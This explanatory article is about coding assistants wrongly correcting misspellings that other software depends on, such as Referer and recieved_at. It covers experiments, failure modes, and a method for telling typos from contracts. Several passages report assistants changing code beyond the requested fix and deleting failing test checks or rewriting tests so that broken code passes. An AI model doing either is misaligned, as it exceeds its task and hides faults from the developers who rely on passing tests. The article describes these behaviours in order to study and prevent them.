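*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 1,000 such problems, built from real functions on GitHub. For each problem, it compared the probability a model assigned to the original code, which ignored the swap, with the probability it assigned to a version adapted to the swap. Every model in the main experiment assigned a higher probability to the original, incorrect code on every problem. In the general-purpose GPT-3 and OPT families, the gap tended to be wider for larger models. In CodeGen, a family trained for programming, size made little difference.

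The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. Anthropic's models were right 10 to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. GPT-4 also failed to write the correct code when given hints over several rounds of conversation.

These results overstate the risk for a frozen misspelling. A model can write `message["recieved"]` by copying an earlier line. In the swap test, it has to work out how the first line changes every later call, and all the names involved have their standard spelling. The test is still relevant to misspellings because it shows that a model can write familiar code even when a plain statement in the prompt makes that code wrong.

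A follow-up, *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025), reused the swap test and still called it very challenging. It trained models on a game about programs that behave differently, then tested whether this helped with swapped names. GPT-4o-mini improved, but the results for GPT-4.1-nano showed that the benefit didn't transfer reliably. Both are small models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

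### Copying slips and deliberate corrections

A false correction can happen in two ways. In a copying slip, the model writes the standard spelling when reproducing a name, as in the example with invented probabilities. In a deliberate correction, the model identifies the spelling as an error and replaces it as part of the edit. It may report the change as an improvement, for instance by adding "fixed a typo in `recieved`" to its summary.

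Language models can identify misspellings, and people commonly use them to check spelling. There is also some evidence that models represent errors in code internally. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained a second network to break down the activity in the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into "features", patterns that respond to particular subjects. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in text or in pictures. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, some features responded to more abstract things, such as bugs in computer code.

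A misspelled variable name is often a bug, so it would make sense for a model that detects bugs to react to odd spellings too. But `recieved` has the same letters whether it is a typo or a misspelling that software depends on, so an internal signal that responds only to the letters would be the same in both cases. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of a feature, since knowing about lies, for example, is different from lying. Similarly, a feature that responds to bugs doesn't show that the model will correct them. To test that, researchers have to change the feature's strength and see whether the model's output changes.

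The two causes call for different remedies. Keeping the exact name close by in the text helps prevent copying slips, as does having ordinary software insert the name so that the model never has to retype it. Telling the model that other programs depend on the spelling may do less, because a slip is a failed attempt to copy the name. A model that deliberately corrects the name lacks this information. It can copy the name but has wrongly concluded that the name should change. Many of these corrections come from a wider habit of over-editing, which means changing more code than the requested fix needs.

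The cause is often hard to tell from the result. A key that is right in nine places and wrong in the tenth looks like a slip. If the assistant has changed the spelling everywhere, including in the tests, and says so in its summary, the change was deliberate. A single wrong key in a short edit could be either. Resisting Correction doesn't separate the causes, since a model that slips while copying and one that treats correction as part of the task would both prefer "priors". The large improvement from one extra example suggests that misunderstanding the task contributed to the errors, at least in PaLM.

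If this division is right, slips should become less common as models copy more accurately. Deliberate corrections could persist or even become more common, because a more capable model spots more misspellings and can change them consistently across a project. None of the experiments above measures this.

### Famous and obscure misspellings

`Referer` is a poor example of the danger because public code is full of programs that read this header, so a model should already favour the misspelling when writing similar code. Models have probably also read many explanations of why the misspelling has to stay, which should discourage deliberate corrections. The same goes for `creat` in Unix code. An assistant that handles both names correctly may still fail on a misspelled field in a company's private order system, where the only evidence for the spelling is the text it has been given.

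However, an unfamiliar name can still be easy to copy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 99.2% of the random strings in the study by Zhang and colleagues, even though it cannot have seen them before. A random string has no standard spelling for the model to write instead. The names at greatest risk should therefore be obscure names that are very close to a common word, such as a private field called `shipmnet_date`, rather than names that only look odd, such as `xq_dt7`.

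This prediction follows from the mechanism, but the experiments described here don't test it. Resisting Correction mixes typos with altered quotations and grammatical changes in ordinary sentences. It doesn't compare famous frozen misspellings with obscure ones, and neither does the work by Zhang and colleagues or by Wen and colleagues.

When a misspelling is well known, a model can also make the opposite mistake and use it where the standard spelling is correct. For example, a model that has learned to produce `Referer` after the word "header" might write `Referer-Policy` instead of `Referrer-Policy`.

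## How a wrong correction gets into code, and how the failure shows

The damage from a false correction depends on what the program does when it looks up a name that isn't there. If the program stops with an error, somebody will probably find the mistake within minutes. If it treats the missing name as normal and carries on, it fails without raising an error, which is called a silent failure.

### Referer on a web server

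Suppose a shop wants to know which websites send it visitors. Its server contains this function:

```python
def source_of(request):
    address = request.headers.get("Referer")
    if address is None:
        return "direct visit"
    return address
```

The `get` method returns the header's value, or Python's empty value `None` if the request has no such header. A developer asks an assistant to shorten the label `direct visit` to `direct`. The assistant retypes the whole function and writes `"Referrer"` in its second line. After the new version goes live, this happens:

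1. A reader clicks a link on `news.example`, and the browser sends the shop a request containing the line `Referer: https://news.example/`.
2. The server's web library stores the address under the name `Referer`.
3. The function looks up `Referrer`. No header has that name, so `get` returns `None`.
4. The function returns `direct`, the label for visitors who typed the address or used a bookmark.
5. The shop's statistics gain one direct visit, and the page loads as usual.

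No step breaks a rule that the program could check. Browsers omit the header when somebody types an address, so the code has to accept its absence, and a lookup under the wrong name returns the same `None`. Using `request.headers["Referer"]` instead would normally raise an error when the header is missing, but it would also do so on every genuine direct visit.

The statistics would show the first sign, because visits from other sites would drop to zero on the day of the release. Anyone who knows the usual figures would notice. An owner who looks once a quarter could lose three months of data, since restoring the spelling doesn't bring back addresses that the program has already thrown away. (The web server's own log may still have them, if it records this header.)

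Some sites use the header to check that a submitted form came from one of their own pages and not from an attacker's. If the check rejects requests that lack the header, the wrong correction blocks every form, and customers will soon complain. If the check accepts such requests, the forms keep working but the site loses the protection.

### creat in a C program

Now take a C program that opens its log file like this:

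```c
int file = creat("visits.log", 0644);
```

If an assistant changes `creat` to `create`, the compiler finds no declaration of `create` in the standard headers. Recent compilers stop with an error. Older ones only warn and assume a type for the function, but the linker then fails because it can't find `create` in the program or its libraries. In both cases, the developer gets an error message containing the wrong name before anyone can run the program. Changing the flag `O_CREAT` to `O_CREATE` also stops the build.

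However, a large project may well have its own function called `create`, since the name is common. If that function is visible where the call is made and accepts the same arguments, the build succeeds and the program calls the wrong function.

Whether a wrong name causes a compile error depends more on how the program uses the name than on the language. A C program that looks up the text `"Referrer"` compiles without errors because the name is a string key, which the compiler doesn't check. Compilers catch many mistakes in the names they do check. *COBOLAssist* (2026), a study of programs that language models write in the old business language COBOL, found that mistakes such as misspelled variable names are uncommon in human-written COBOL but frequent in the models' code. These mistakes take time to fix, but the compiler reports them.

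### Where false corrections enter

An assistant can introduce a false correction during several ordinary tasks:

| Task | Example | What would normally catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a new call | `SHStripMneumonic` becomes `SHStripMnemonic` in C++ | The compiler |
| Reading a service's reply | the JSON field `recieved` becomes `received` | A run-time error if the program requires the field, otherwise nothing |
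| Editing nearby code | `"Referer"` becomes `"Referrer"` during an unrelated fix | An existing test that uses the real header name |
| Carrying out "fix the typos" | a library's public function `get_adress` becomes `get_address` everywhere | Nothing in the library's own project, but its users' programs break |
| Translating code | a Python program's key `recieved` becomes `received` in Go | A test that runs both versions on the same real data |
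| Querying a database | the column `recieved_at` becomes `received_at` | An error from the database, with some exceptions |
| Reviewing code | the assistant suggests `"Referrer"` and a developer accepts | A test, if the project runs its tests again after the change |

Writing to a wrong name is usually less likely to raise an error than reading from one. In Python, reading `message["received"]` raises an error if the key doesn't exist, but the assignment `message["received"] = today` creates it. The message then has two keys, and the one that other programs read, `recieved`, keeps its old value or stays missing. When a program sends the wrong field to another company's service, the service may reject the unrecognized field or ignore it.

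When a developer asks an assistant to "fix the typos", the assistant has no reason to leave a misspelled name alone unless something shows that other software depends on it. If it renames `get_adress` in only half the places, the project's own build or tests will probably fail. Renaming the function everywhere hides the damage, because the build and tests pass. The failure then appears in somebody else's project, perhaps months later, when they install the new version of the library.

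Translation into another programming language forces the assistant to retype every name, and it has good reasons to change many of them, because languages have different naming conventions. A correct Go version of a program that reads the key `recieved` could contain this:

```go
type Order struct {
    Received string `json:"recieved"`
}
```

`Received` is an identifier inside the new program, so the assistant can spell it correctly. The label after it gives the name of the JSON field, which has to stay misspelled. If the assistant corrects the label too, Go's standard JSON decoder will by default ignore the unknown field `recieved`, leave `Received` empty and report no error.

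In code review, the assistant may see only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. It usually can't see the program at the other end of the connection, which uses the same misspelling. The suggestion looks like a routine spelling correction, so the developer who has to approve it can catch the mistake only if they already know that the other program uses the misspelled name.

### Changes beyond the requested fix

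The table's third row depends on how often assistants change code that they had no need to touch. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this over-editing with 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with tests. They took the correct solution to each problem and inserted one or two small bugs, such as `<` in place of `<=`. They kept the problem only if the damaged version failed its tests. The smallest repair was therefore known in advance: undo the inserted bugs. Half of the problems needed a change to just one token. (A token here is a unit of Python code, such as a name, an operator or a piece of quoted text, and not the fragment of a word that a language model reads.)

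The main measure is excess edit distance. The distance *d* between two versions of a function is the number of tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. If *C* is the damaged function, *G* the smallest repair and *M* the model's repair, the excess is

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

For a function of 100 tokens, a model that replaces 31 tokens where one would do has an excess of 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. Zhu and colleagues averaged the excess over repairs that passed the tests. The models differed widely when the request was simply to fix the function. These are some of the results for models in their reasoning modes:

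| Model | Repairs that passed | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 |

In one problem with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Large edits can be justified, so a human annotator reviewed 100 of the passing repairs with high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

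To find out what the models were changing, the researchers took five leading models' repairs of a larger set of 2,000 damaged functions and selected the 530 that passed the tests with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 labelled each repair, and a repair could have several labels. The two most common were "defensive generalization" (64.2%), which means adding checks and fallbacks, and "data-flow rewrite" (63.2%), which means solving the task again instead of patching the code. "Contract drift" (34.7%), which means changing a function's outputs or its effects on the rest of the system, is closer to a false correction. In one example, a function wrote its processor measurements as one record per line, and GPT-5.5's repair wrote a single JSON array instead. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line could no longer parse it.

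The 34.7% applies only to heavily over-edited repairs, but GPT-5.5 also found contract drift in small edits when it labelled all 8,195 passing repairs. Among repairs with an excess above zero and up to 0.1, it was the most common label, at 17.9%. Weighting each group by its size puts contract drift at about a fifth of all passing repairs. The contract drift label is the least reliable in the study. When five models labelled the same 500 repairs, their agreement on it was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 for the other labels.

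The study did not test misspelled names. Its prompts also prohibited changes to the function's name, parameters or description, which rules out some of the relevant renaming. A false correction would barely increase excess edit distance. The median function had 102 tokens, so changing one string key adds about 0.01. If the tests still passed, a model that made one false correction in every function but otherwise repaired perfectly would have a lower excess than any model in the table.

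The habit of changing working code does carry over. Zhu and colleagues describe models that behave as if they had been asked for robust code, and so treat working code as something to improve. *RepoDebug* (2025), a debugging test that covers whole projects, likewise found models changing code unrelated to the error. A model that does this could easily "improve" an odd-looking key too. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, o4-mini fixed the bug but also renamed nearby variables. Renaming is usually harmless for local variables, but not for a string key at a boundary.

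### Database queries

Most databases return an error when a query uses the wrong column name, such as `received_at` for a column named `recieved_at`. An assistant that can read the error has a good chance of correcting the query.

SQLite, a small database that many programs include as a component, doesn't always do this. Consider this query on the same table:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE "received_at" IS NOT NULL;
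```

Double quotes are supposed to mark a name in SQL, but when SQLite finds no column with that name, it can treat the quoted name as text. If a coding assistant wrongly corrects a quoted column name in a query for orders whose arrival date is not null, SQLite can check the text instead of the date. Text is never null, so the query then returns every order, including those that never arrived. Without the quotes, the same query would fail with an error.

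In a comment in SQLite's source code, the developer responsible apologises to the "countless programmers" this has frustrated. The behaviour was meant to match an old version of MySQL, another database. A huge amount of existing SQL now relies on it, so SQLite has kept it for much the same reason that HTTP has kept `Referer`. In a SQLite forum thread, however, Brasfield and Youren (2023) discuss a change that stopped double-quoted text from working by default. Brasfield calls the change permanent, but users can turn the old behaviour back on, so the same wrong query may fail on one copy of SQLite and run on another.

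This can undermine tests too. In *sqlite3 double quote behavior*, Schroeven (2022) quotes John Parejko, a Python programmer who had just discovered that some of his tests against an SQLite database had not failed when they should have.

Wrong values are harder to catch than wrong names. A query that looks for `'cancelled'` when the stored status is `canceled` is valid and returns no rows, as it would if nobody had cancelled anything. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, give a similar example in which a model searched a column for `legal` when the stored value was `Legal`. They examined 4,602 incorrect queries from four systems that use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Across all runs, their counts add up to 67 cases of nonexistent table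 or column names and 339 searches for a value the column cannot contain. In the GPT-4o runs alone, the figures are 2 and 41.

The better model almost stopped inventing names but still often got values wrong. Shen and colleagues note that the prompts could not list every permitted value, whereas they did include the relevant table and column names. That fits the idea that a model falls back on the spelling it expects when the prompt doesn't contain the exact one. Both models are old, and the study counted ordinary mistakes rather than corrections of misspelled columns, so the results don't show how often false corrections happen. They do suggest that stored values deserve more suspicion than column names, because the database will return an error for a wrong column name.

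### Tests that repeat the mistake

Developers often ask an assistant to write tests along with the code. For the shop's function, the assistant might produce this one:

```python
def test_source_of():
    request = FakeRequest(headers={"Referrer": "https://news.example/"})
    assert source_of(request) == "https://news.example/"
```

`FakeRequest` stands in for a real browser request. The test puts an address under `Referrer`, the function looks up `Referrer`, and the test passes. This shows only that the assistant used the same spelling in both places, because the test never compares that spelling with the one browsers send.

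Such a test is worse than no test, because it fails on correct code. If a colleague later notices the mistake and restores `"Referer"` in the function, the lookup returns `None`, the function returns `direct` and the test fails. The colleague, or another assistant told to make all tests pass, may conclude that the restored spelling is the bug.

A test can catch a false correction only if it was written before the change or takes its spelling from an outside source, such as a recorded browser request. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example. The tests called a function named `test_duplicate`, but a small model had named it `contains_duplicate`, which is arguably better. The tests failed because they could not find the function. When prompted to correct the error, the model changed the name and kept the rest of its code. These tests were fixed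 in advance, but an assistant that can edit tests could have made everything pass by using `contains_duplicate` in both the tests and the code.

### Documented cases

No controlled study appears to have measured how often coding assistants correct frozen misspellings. Public incident reports would be a poor guide to the frequency, since much of the code at risk is private and few companies publish a report about one wrong letter in a field name. The nearest evidence comes from research on database queries, which compares the names a model writes with the names in a real database.

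Early systems sometimes replaced a column's name with a more ordinary one. *Blar-SQL* (2024) shows a model querying `street` when the column was `MailStreet`, and `Code` when it was `CDSCode`. Such changes belong to the largest group of errors in that study, at 41.6%, which also includes columns that the model invented or assigned to the wrong table.

*Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) describes an assistant for ALeRCE, a service that classifies changing objects in the night sky. The assistant's developers tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and noticed during development that models tended to rename columns. For example, one query contained `xmatch.dist AS distance`, which reads the real `dist` column but labels it `distance` in the result.

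`dist` is an abbreviation, not a misspelling, but the change is of the same type, from an odd form that the software uses to a full dictionary word. The query was valid and returned the right numbers, so the database reported no error. The mismatch appeared one step later, when the developers compared the returned column names with the expected ones. They solved it with ordinary software that reads each query and recovers the original names. Their published prompt includes a rule against renaming tables or columns unless the user asks, but the paper doesn't say whether they added it before or after they saw the problem.

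## How to check whether an odd spelling is a typo or a contract

The spelling alone can't show whether another program depends on a name such as `recieved_at`. To find out, a developer, or an assistant that can search files and run commands, can identify what kind of place the name appears in, search the project for the same spelling, examine other software that may use the name, read the project's history, and test the corrected spelling. For many names, the first one or two checks are enough.

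### Step 1: Classify the place

Each occurrence needs to be classified separately, because one line can use the same spelling in different ways. In `recieved = reply["recieved"]`, the first `recieved` is a local variable and the second is a string key.

| Place | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | No program reads it, so a correction is safe | Some tools do read comments |
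| Displayed text | Only people read it | A test or script may search for the message, and translation files may use it as a key |
| Local variable | Only one function uses it | If it is a parameter, Python callers can use its name, as in `save(recieved=today)` |
| Exported name | Code in other projects may use it | If the project has never released it, probably nobody outside depends on it yet |
| String key | Another program or saved data may contain the same key | Both ends may be in the same file |
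| File name | Imports, links and build scripts may contain it | The program may find the file by its folder and ignore the name |
| Test data | It may be a copy of real input, or misspelled on purpose | Somebody may simply have mistyped it |

The source of Go's web library contains two of these exceptions next to each other. The line `//go:linkname parseBasicAuth` looks like a comment, but the compiler treats it as an instruction. The name of the function below it, `parseBasicAuth`, begins with a lower-case letter, which in Go makes the function private to its package. Other projects call it anyway. Go's developers name one of them in a "hall of shame" above `parseBasicAuth` and warn against removing the function.

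Exported names need particular care when an assistant is tidying code. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched Python projects for changes that could break other people's code, such as renamed functions. AI agents made such changes less often than people when fixing bugs (2.69% of file changes against 5.32%), but more often when restructuring code (6.72% against 4.36%) or doing chores (9.35% against 4.95%). The study counted a change whether or not anyone used the function, and its method doesn't cover string keys.

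### Step 2: Search the project for the same letters

Names often change form at a boundary. Django, a framework for building websites in Python, stores the header `Referer` as `HTTP_REFERER`, and a database column called `recieved_at` may become `recievedAt` in JavaScript. A search for the misspelled part alone, ignoring capitals, finds all these variants:

```
git grep -i reciev
```

The search should include files that nobody edits by hand: generated code, schemas (which list the permitted fields), migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) and fixtures (saved data for tests). By default, `git grep` searches only files tracked by Git, the program that records the project's history. Projects often don't track generated files, so these need a separate search with a tool such as `grep`.

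An editor's rename command is a poor substitute for checking what depends on a name. *Bugs in the Shadows*, a 2025 study of these commands for Python, lists a reported bug in which the tool renamed a method but not the calls to it. *How Do I Refactor This?*, a 2021 study of questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, quotes a developer who wanted to rename database objects along with everything that referred to them. The study found that requests like this went beyond the tools' standard features.

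If the search finds the same misspelling everywhere, that is often only weak evidence of a contract. In *CSRF_FAILRE_TEMPLATE is misspelled*, adehnert reported a Django variable that lacked the "u" of "failure". The misspelled name appeared twice in one file, once where the code defined it and once where the code used it. The two had to match for the code to work, so the match didn't show that anyone else needed the name. Another project could have imported the variable, but it only held the text of a built-in error page. A Django developer corrected both places and commented that they didn't see what problem the misspelling was causing.

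Evidence helps distinguish a typo from a contract only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. A spelling used consistently throughout a project can still be a typo, because developers copy names and editors autocomplete them. A match between independent sources, such as the project's code and a recorded reply from another company's service, is stronger evidence of a contract. If the same programmer spelled `received` correctly everywhere except in one key, that also suggests the misspelling was deliberate.

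A spelling that appears only once in a project can still be a contract if something outside the project depends on it. The blog post *The spelling error made 200 billion times a day* describes a system for collecting server logs whose default parser, the code that splits each log line into fields, stored the web address under `referer`. When the post's author wrote a second parser for another type of log, a text editor suggested changing the field to `referrer`. The author accepted, but existing dashboards and reports needed the old name, and "all hell broke loose". Searching the new parser would not have shown that the old spelling was required.

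### Step 3: Examine the other side

For a function from another package, the best evidence is the source code of the installed version, which may differ from the latest one online. For a web service, the best evidence is a real reply, saved exactly as it arrived. If the reply contains `recieved_at`, the service currently uses that name. A reply without the field is weaker evidence, because many services leave out fields that have no value.

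Documentation is easier to get, but its examples can contain the dictionary spelling by mistake. The manual for HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, once had this example:

```
capture request header Referrer len 15
```

Anyone who copied the uncorrected name would have told HAProxy to record a header that browsers don't send. The commit *FIX* (a commit is a recorded change to a project) corrected the name to `Referer`, and its author asked for the same correction in three older versions.

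An explicit statement about the spelling is much better evidence than an example, because it shows that the writer noticed the spelling and wasn't just copying it. For instance, the *Referer* page in the manual for curl, a widely used download tool, states that the header "is misspelled but that is how it is supposed to be".

For a public protocol, the current version of the standard is the authority on the name. People still quote RFC 2616, for example, but the page with Roche's proposed correction lists six later RFCs that replaced it. The current standard has the same spelling. If a standard and a real service disagree, the standard shows who is at fault, but a program that has to work with that service today needs the name the service accepts.

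### Step 4: Read the history

`git blame` shows which commit last changed a line. That is often not the commit that introduced the name, because somebody may have reformatted the file years later. To find when a term was introduced, Git's manual recommends `git log -S`, which lists the commits that changed the number of times the text occurs.

This can miss the most useful commit. Suppose a developer once added a warning to an existing line:

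```diff
- arrived = reply["recieved_at"]
+ arrived = reply["recieved_at"]  # sic, the courier's spelling
```

`git log -S'recieved_at'` skips the commit because the name occurs once before the change and once after it. Hamano (2012), in *[PATCH] gitk*, explained that the option `-G` instead finds commits that add or remove a matching line. That option would find this commit.

The word "sic" shows that somebody noticed the spelling and left it, but not why. An early version of Go had only the comment `referer [sic]` beside its field for the Referer header. Cox (2009), in *document http*, replaced it with an explanation that the request itself uses this spelling. He also explained that a separate field is useful because the compiler can catch `req.Referrer`, but not `Header["Referrer"]`. A later developer can check that explanation, whereas a bare "sic" could be out of date if the software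 on the other side has since corrected its spelling.

An odd spelling is also more likely to be a contract if somebody corrected the spelling around it and deliberately left it alone. treborhudson, in *[patch] Various spelling corrections to docs*, corrected Django's documentation but kept "referer", explaining that the HTTP specifications misspell it.

A reverted correction is harder to interpret. Kortchinsky (2021), in *Revert "[NFC] Fix typos"*, undid a set of spelling corrections in the compiler project LLVM, where "NFC" stands for "no functional change", without giving a reason in the commit message. A correction may have broken something, but the cause could also have been unrelated. In LoxiGen's *Revert "Fix typo"*, the developers undid a correction because another change had already fixed the same typo. Anyone who read only the first words of that message would think the developers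 had rejected the correction.

Many commit histories don't explain why the code changed. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for more informative commit messages, argues that messages such as "refactor: clean up utils" convey almost nothing about the reason. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) points out that one huge commit and a series of small ones can contain the same changes but behave differently when someone searches the history. If the misspelling arrived in a commit with 200 other files, the commit message probably won't mention it.

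How much assistants gain from reading commit history is uncertain. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), researchers told four Qwen models to run `git log` and `git blame` before editing any file. Scores on a set of programming tasks rose, by 17.13% for one model. But the test projects still contained commits made after each task's starting point, which could reveal the answer. When the researchers removed that information, all four scores fell below those with the instructions. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent given the history may not use it well, and recommends training agents to check old explanations against the code and tests.

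### Step 5: Try the change with the real counterpart

The last check is to run the program with each spelling against whatever is on the other side, such as a service's test system or a copy of the real database. The run with the original spelling is a control, and without it a result is easy to misread:

| Original spelling | Dictionary spelling | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The other side depends on the original |
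| Works | Works | Nothing here depends on the name, the other side accepts both, or the test never uses the name |
| Fails | Works | The original is a typo |
| Fails | Fails | The test has some other fault |

A test of the corrected spelling has to check that the right value arrived, because checking only for errors will miss a silent failure. The result also applies only to the software it was tested with, so a correction can work with the current phone app and still break last year's version.

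A mock of the service can't show whether an odd spelling is a typo or a contract, because the mock may repeat the mistake, as the shop's `FakeRequest` did. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) studied 2,168 projects and found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits to tests.

An assistant may also get a failing test to pass by removing the check that failed. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined tests with mocks written by DeepSeek and three agents based on it. Among the agents' failures, 66.67% in Java and 81.54% in Python involved checks of how the code uses a mock, and leaving the check out accounted for more than 44% in both languages. A check that the program sends exactly `recieved_at` could easily be lost this way, so anyone who relies on a passing test should confirm that the assistant hasn't edited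 it.

### Django ticket 1096

About 20 years ago, bretthoerner, in *request.META['HTTP_REFERER'] is misspelled*, reported the header's name to Django's developers as an error. He had tried the dictionary spelling and took a while to work out why his code failed. He had also seen the misspelling in web standards documents, always followed by "[sic]", and wondered whether he was missing something.

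The first person to reply closed the ticket as invalid, called the misspelling "sad but true", and noted that Google found 1,540,000 pages for `HTTP_REFERER` and 18,100 for `HTTP_REFERRER`. A second commenter pointed out that JavaScript uses "referrer". A third later quoted the sentence in RFC 2616 that acknowledges the misspelling.

The conclusion was right, but the page count was the weakest evidence available. It gave the right answer here because `HTTP_REFERER` is rarely used for anything but this header, and the ratio was 85 to 1. The same comparison would fail for a private field called `recieved_at`, because nearly all public pages would use `received_at` and none would be about the company's system. The RFC is much stronger evidence because it defines the name. The reporter's failed attempt was also good evidence because it was half of the test in step 5.

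The same false alarm occurred in DokuWiki, a wiki program written in PHP. In *Spelling error in "inc/common.php" at line 673*, morgan (2005) told the developers that `HTTP_REFERER` should have a double "r". A developer answered "No it shouldn't" the same day, explained that the original specification had misspelled the header, and linked to the PHP manual. The developer went straight to step 3 without comparing how common the two spellings were.

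### A worked example

Suppose that a shop's Python program records when a courier receives a parcel. The courier's service sends the details as JSON, which the program has already turned into the dictionary `parcel`:

```python
# The courier sends recieved_at in UTC.
def record_receipt(db, parcel):
    recieved_at = parcel["recieved_at"]
    db.execute(
        "UPDATE orders SET recieved_at = ? WHERE id = ?",
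        (recieved_at, parcel["id"]),
    )
```

A developer searches the project for `reciev` and finds the misspelling in two more files: a migration that creates the column `recieved_at`, and a fixture labelled as a reply from the courier. The courier's manual spells the field `received_at`, so the developer requests a real reply from the courier's test system. The reply contains `recieved_at`, so the manual is wrong. The column in the live database is also named `recieved_at`.

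| Place | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | It quotes the name of the courier's field | Leave it, although changing it would break nothing |
| Local variable | Both uses are inside this function | Typo, safe to correct |
| JSON key | A real reply contains this spelling | Contract with the courier |
| Database column | The migration and the live database contain this spelling | Contract with the stored data |

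The corrected function therefore contains both spellings:

```python
# The courier sends recieved_at in UTC.
def record_receipt(db, parcel):
    received_at = parcel["recieved_at"]
    db.execute(
        "UPDATE orders SET recieved_at = ? WHERE id = ?",
        (received_at, parcel["id"]),
    )
```

It may look half-finished, and a later reader could be tempted to correct the rest. If the comment had been ordinary prose, such as "save when the parcel was recieved", the developer should have corrected the spelling.

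The JSON key and the column are separate contracts, even though they share a spelling. The courier controls the key, while the shop controls the column and could rename it with a migration. If the courier corrects its field next year, the shop will have to change `parcel["recieved_at"]` and leave the SQL alone. The history might show that the shop's developers copied the courier's spelling when they created the column, but since then the column's name has depended on the shop's own stored data and queries.

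### When to correct without further checks

No search can prove that nobody depends on a name, so at some point the developer has to decide under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the spelling is a contract, *b* the benefit of correcting a typo and *c* the cost of breaking a contract. Leaving the spelling alone gains and costs nothing. Correcting it gains *b* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *c* with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile on average only if

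(1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose that correcting a typo saves later readers 2 minutes and that finding and repairing a broken contract takes 240 minutes. Correcting the spelling then saves time on average only if the chance that it is a contract is below 2 / 242, or about 0.8%. A developer who is 98% sure that the spelling is a typo should check further before correcting it, because the remaining 2% chance is above that threshold. Both times are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured either one.

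The threshold depends heavily on how the failure would show up. If a compiler would catch the mistake and the repair would take 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 2 / 22, or about 9%. If a silent failure would take up three working days, or 1,440 minutes, it falls to about 0.14%. So the same odd spelling can be worth correcting in a function name but not in a JSON field.

Another search is worth its cost only if the result could change the decision. Take a search that finds evidence of a contract 90% of the time when there is one, and wrongly suggests one for 10% of typos. With *b* and *c* at 2 and 240 minutes, its value depends on *p* as follows:

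| *p* before the search | Best choice without it | *p* if it finds nothing | Most time worth spending on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Correct | 0.01% | 1 second |
| 2% | Leave | 0.2% | 77 seconds |
| 5% | Leave | 0.6% | 31 seconds |
| 60% | Leave | 14% | None |

In the 5% row, 85.5% of cases are typos for which the search finds nothing, and 0.5% are contracts that the search misses. Correcting the spelling whenever the search finds nothing saves an average of 0.855 × 2 − 0.005 × 240 = 0.51 minutes, or about 31 seconds. At 60%, *p* stays far above the threshold even when the search finds nothing, so the developer would leave the spelling alone either way. A stronger check, such as a real reply from the service, could still settle the question.

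Two weak searches can be worth running together even if neither is worth running alone. If a search detects only 80% of contracts and finds nothing, a *p* of 5% falls to about 1.2%, which is still above the threshold. A second, independent search of the same quality would lower it to about 0.3%, and the pair is worth about a minute. But two searches of the same project are not independent, since both will miss a program outside it, so the second search should cover a different place.

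In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of reasoning to decide when an agent should run another check of its code. They tested six models on nine sets of programming problems. When the full test cost less than about a tenth of what a correct solution was worth, running it every time worked best. Combining several cheap, imperfect checks helped most when the full test cost at least as much as the solution was worth. For a misspelled name, this suggests that an assistant should start with step 5 if the real service's test system answers within seconds.

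Assistants may need to be told the probabilities to make such decisions well. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contained a prize. It could guess at once or first look inside a box, which reduced the prize. The model followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and in 94% with them. The benefit was much smaller on a more realistic task, reading data files of unknown format, where estimated probabilities raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. In a real project, somebody has to estimate *p* first, and a rough figure for each kind of place in step 1 would be a reasonable start.

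## Whether to leave, report, ask about or correct the spelling

An assistant can correct a misspelled name, leave it alone, report the spelling in its reply, or ask before it acts. The right response depends on both the request and what the check found.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it and say nothing | The name works, and the task has nothing to do with spelling | A typo survives |
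| Leave it and report it | The spelling may be causing a fault, or the person would expect it to have changed | The person reads a sentence they didn't need |
| Ask first | Only the person knows the answer, and a wrong guess would be expensive | Work stops until somebody replies |
| Correct it | The request covers the name, and the check found nothing else that depends on it | Other software breaks |

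### An unrelated bug fix

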